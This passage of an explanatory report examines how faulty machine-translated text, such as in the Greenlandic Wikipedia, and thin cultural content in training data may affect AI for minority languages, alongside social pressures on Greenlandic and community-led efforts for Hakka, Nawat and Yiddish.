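| Actually Hebrew | 21.9% |
| Other | 6.2% |

Fewer than half of the pages were reliably Yiddish, and closing a Wikipedia edition would do nothing about the translated websites.

### Why errors can return more easily

A fixed amount of bad text matters more in a small collection. If volunteers add 500,000 words of faulty translation to a language that has a million words of good text online, a third of its online text will be faulty. In a language with a billion good words, the same addition would make up 0.05%.

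Wikipedia can also influence which other pages developers collect. Tatariya and colleagues note that many developers sort Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, by language using software trained on Wikipedia text. Some developers also use Wikipedia as the model of good writing when they filter web text. If an edition is full of errors, the sorting software could learn the language's features incorrectly, and the filter could favor pages with the same errors.

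In model collapse, rare items drop out of the data by chance. Faulty translation can also add words and constructions that no speaker uses. The loop would need five steps, and the evidence varies from step to step.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People publish faulty machine translations as articles | Documented for Greenlandic |
| The articles stay online because few editors can correct them | Documented for Greenlandic |
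| Developers train models on small editions of Wikipedia | Documented for several languages, but not for a specific Greenlandic translator |
| The faulty articles make the models worse | Tested indirectly |
| People use the worse models to write more articles | Inferred |

In an indirect test, Tatariya and colleagues trained language models on the raw editions and on the filtered ones. The models trained on filtered text mostly did as well or better, and those for the poorest editions gained the most. Cleaning can therefore help, but the filters mainly removed duplicates. For a direct test, researchers could train one translation model with the machine-translated articles and another without them, then ask Greenlandic readers to compare the results.

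The history of the Greenlandic edition doesn't prove the last step either. One kind of translator produced its early nonsense and another kind produced the later nonsense, but the committee didn't say that the later tools had learned from the earlier articles. A translation tool can also improve despite bad articles if its developer finds better text elsewhere.

The amount of better-quality text available varies between languages. Eurac Research says that Wikipedia can be one of the main bodies of online text in a language like Greenlandic. This is plausible, but it gives no figure. In Yiddish, Wikipedia is a minor source. Katz and colleagues assembled a collection of 915 million words, of which 2.8 million (0.3%) came from Wikipedia and 79% came from digitised books.

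### The cost of replacing bad data

A community could dilute faulty text by producing more good text, but this is expensive. In their position paper of May 2026, Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people for the text in a training collection would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Communities that can't afford this may use generated text instead and so contaminate their own data.

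Contamination could then increase the amount of data needed to improve a system. Jarvis and colleagues use a simple theoretical model in which cutting a system's error to a tenth takes ten times as much data, or a hundred times as much if a tenth of the data is synthetic. They acknowledge that the model may be pessimistic. The result also depends on the quality of the synthetic text, so the hundredfold figure is not an estimate for any real language.

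Jarvis and colleagues suggest two further reasons why small languages might be more vulnerable. Models often handle a small language partly through patterns learned from larger ones, and additional training might weaken the small language first. Some languages, such as Greenlandic, also build long words out of many parts and so have more rare word forms. A remedy that works in English might therefore fail in Greenlandic. Both hypotheses are plausible, but the researchers did not measure the damage in a community's language.

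### The Culture Funnel

If a model's first training stage gives it a poor picture of a culture, later stages could correct it. In *The Culture Funnel* (June 2026), Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues examined how much opportunity those stages provide to do so. They used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets by whether each contained cultural content, such as customs, food, festivals, values or stereotypes.

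| Kind of data | Dataset | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages for the first training stage | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Instructions with example answers | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% |
| Requests for training on preferences | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Reasoning problems | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |
| Prompts written by a multilingual community | Aya | 68.0% |
| People's conversations with AI | ShareLM | 23.9% |

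Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline across the stages. The share does fall a lot after the first stage, but it is higher in the preference data than in the instructions. The mix of subjects explains part of the fall, because mathematics rarely contains cultural references and makes up 42% of the labelled instructions and 89% of the reasoning problems. But the share also falls within the humanities and arts, from 88% of web pages to 49% of instructions and 36% of preference requests.

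Some of this decline comes from the method. The researchers labelled whole web pages but only the user's side of the later data, and a short question has less room for cultural content. A question about breakfast that names no country might not be labelled as cultural, even though the answer has to describe a particular culture's breakfast. The web sample also included 100,000 English pages and 10,000 from each of the other languages, so it gave small languages far more weight than they have in the full collection.

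The model's cultural labels are uncertain. Their agreement with the majority of human judges ranged from 0.11 to 0.61 depending on the language, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human judges agreed with one another about as poorly. Errors of this size could shift the percentages but are unlikely to explain a fall from 65% to 12%.

People's conversations with AI contained cultural content about twice as often as the instructions that developers use for training. Page length does not distort this comparison, because the researchers labelled only what the user wrote in both cases. Developers could therefore increase the cultural share of their training data considerably and still train models for what people ask. Aya shows that they can get such data by inviting people from many language communities to write prompts.

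Adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places it covered, but beyond a certain point it did not increase the share of cultural content. The study measures how much cultural content reaches each stage, and it includes majority cultures, so a question about meeting Americans counts as much as one about a festival in Nepal. It does not measure how often minority interpretations reach each stage.

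The paper's subtitle, *You Can't Align What isn't in the Data*, is too strong as a general explanation, because Veselovsky and colleagues showed that models can learn a local fact in the first stage and leave it out until a prompt names the country. It is more convincing for small languages. If most of the Greenlandic in the first stage is bad, and later stages contain little about Greenland, developers have few chances to correct what the model has learned.

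### Schools, offices and migration

*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, an October 2026 paper on Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan, reviews experiments on homogenised writing and on models trained on generated text. It accepts them as evidence of plausible mechanisms but not as "direct proof of minority-language decline". A worse model would not prove that a language was losing speakers. The paper also distinguishes two ways AI could contribute to such a decline. Generated text could replace more varied human writing, or people could switch to a larger language because the AI works better in it. The second could happen even if no model were trained on generated text.

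In Greenland, people had strong reasons to use Danish long before translation software existed. Greenlandic has been the official language since 2009, but Danish remains the usual language of administration because Danes, who often don't speak Greenlandic, fill many of the administrative jobs that require higher education, as Eurac Research explains. Pupils can learn in Greenlandic in the lower years, but Danish becomes the main language in upper secondary school, and the University of Greenland teaches mostly in Danish and English. Only ten education programmes can be completed in Greenlandic alone, according to Sermitsiaq's *10 uddannelser kan gennemføres på grønlandsk alene* (2026).

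Children who migrate also lose people to talk to in their language, and better software can't fully replace them. Kierstein (2026) reports in *Sådan kan vi give dem adgang til en del af deres sprog* that Copenhagen's schoolchildren long had no mother-tongue lessons in Greenlandic. The city set aside money for lessons in 2025, and three of the children who now attend go partly to meet others with a Greenlandic background.

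These causes explain the pressure on Greenlandic more convincingly than Wikipedia does. They affect which language people need for a diploma or a job, while the encyclopedia had almost no Greenlandic contributors. Its nonsense could still mislead a learner abroad who has no teacher to ask. AI could also strengthen the older pressures, because a student who already needs Danish for school has another reason to use it if a chatbot gives better answers in Danish.

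So avoiding AI would not necessarily protect a language. Massey University's *AI speaks English* presents research on making AI work for all languages as a way to help prevent a widening digital divide from causing language loss. The Hakka paper suggests a way to test this concern. Researchers could compare people who are equally fluent in a minority language and equally willing to use it, and see whether those with a poorer AI tool switch to the dominant language more often.

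Better tools can also favour one variety of a small language over others. Speakers of Tunumiisut in eastern Greenland and Inuktun in the far north already have to use the western standard at school and with officials. An assistant trained on official Greenlandic would probably reproduce that standard, which might help Greenlandic compete with Danish but also give eastern and northern speakers another reason to stop using their own varieties.

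### Rebuilding with a community's own text

*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* proposes a route to recovery that goes beyond collecting more text. It has four parts.

- The materials should cover different dialects, generations and kinds of speech, and record where each item came from.
- The model should preserve those differences in its answers.
- The service should help people with tasks they want to do in the language.
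- The community should have authority over what developers collect, how they may reuse it and how they correct mistakes.

The paper would judge success by whether people use the language for more purposes, contribute to it and circulate what they make. More machine-written Hakka text would not count. Giving a model web search would not be enough either. The paper cites experiments by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues in which web search improved a model's factual answers about cultures but did not make them seem more culturally familiar, and could make them more stereotyped.

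The Wikipedia in Nawat, a language spoken mainly in El Salvador, lay dormant for many years. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that a local group revived it by organising volunteers and training them in the technical work. It became an official edition in January 2026, after 16 years in the Incubator. The Greenlandic edition could be revived the same way, but only if enough speakers want it, and the committee saw little sign that they do.

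Developers in Inuit Nunangat, the Inuit homeland in Canada, are also concerned about control over language technology. In *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* (Baker, 2026), they say communities should keep ownership of Inuktitut tools to guard against malicious uses of AI.

The Yiddish project is the clearest example of what well-chosen text can do, though university researchers ran it. Katz and colleagues collected text from the Yiddish Book Center's digital library of more than 12,000 books, two discussion forums, newspapers and other sources. They then trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B further on this text and some English, which took about 207 hours on a single chip. Generations of writers had produced the books, which fits Jarvis and colleagues' point that text can be far more expensive than computing.

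The resulting model did better than open models of similar size across the researchers' Yiddish tests. It also wrote more natural Yiddish, while the general models' Yiddish tended to be too German or to read like a translation. Adding text in related languages (German, Hebrew, Polish and Russian) helped only a little, and inconsistently.

Katz and colleagues based their main translation test on 5,287 sentences written by Yiddish writers and translated into English by people. Earlier tests had started from English. But three of the project's other tests relied on machine-translated questions, because no Yiddish originals existed. A model that understood Yiddish better than the translation software could therefore lose marks on questions the software had mistranslated.

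Few small languages could repeat this result. Yiddish has roughly a million speakers and a large printed literature, and the forums supplied current usage that old books lack. A language passed on mainly through speech would need recordings and people to transcribe them.

The project's data rules do more to protect privacy than to give the community control. The researchers used the books under an agreement with the Yiddish Book Center. They collected forum posts, which make up 19% of the words, only from public pages, removed usernames and timestamps, and shuffled the text to break up conversations. The rules rely on the posts being public, whereas the Hakka paper proposes that the community also have a say in whether developers may use such material and what they build with it.
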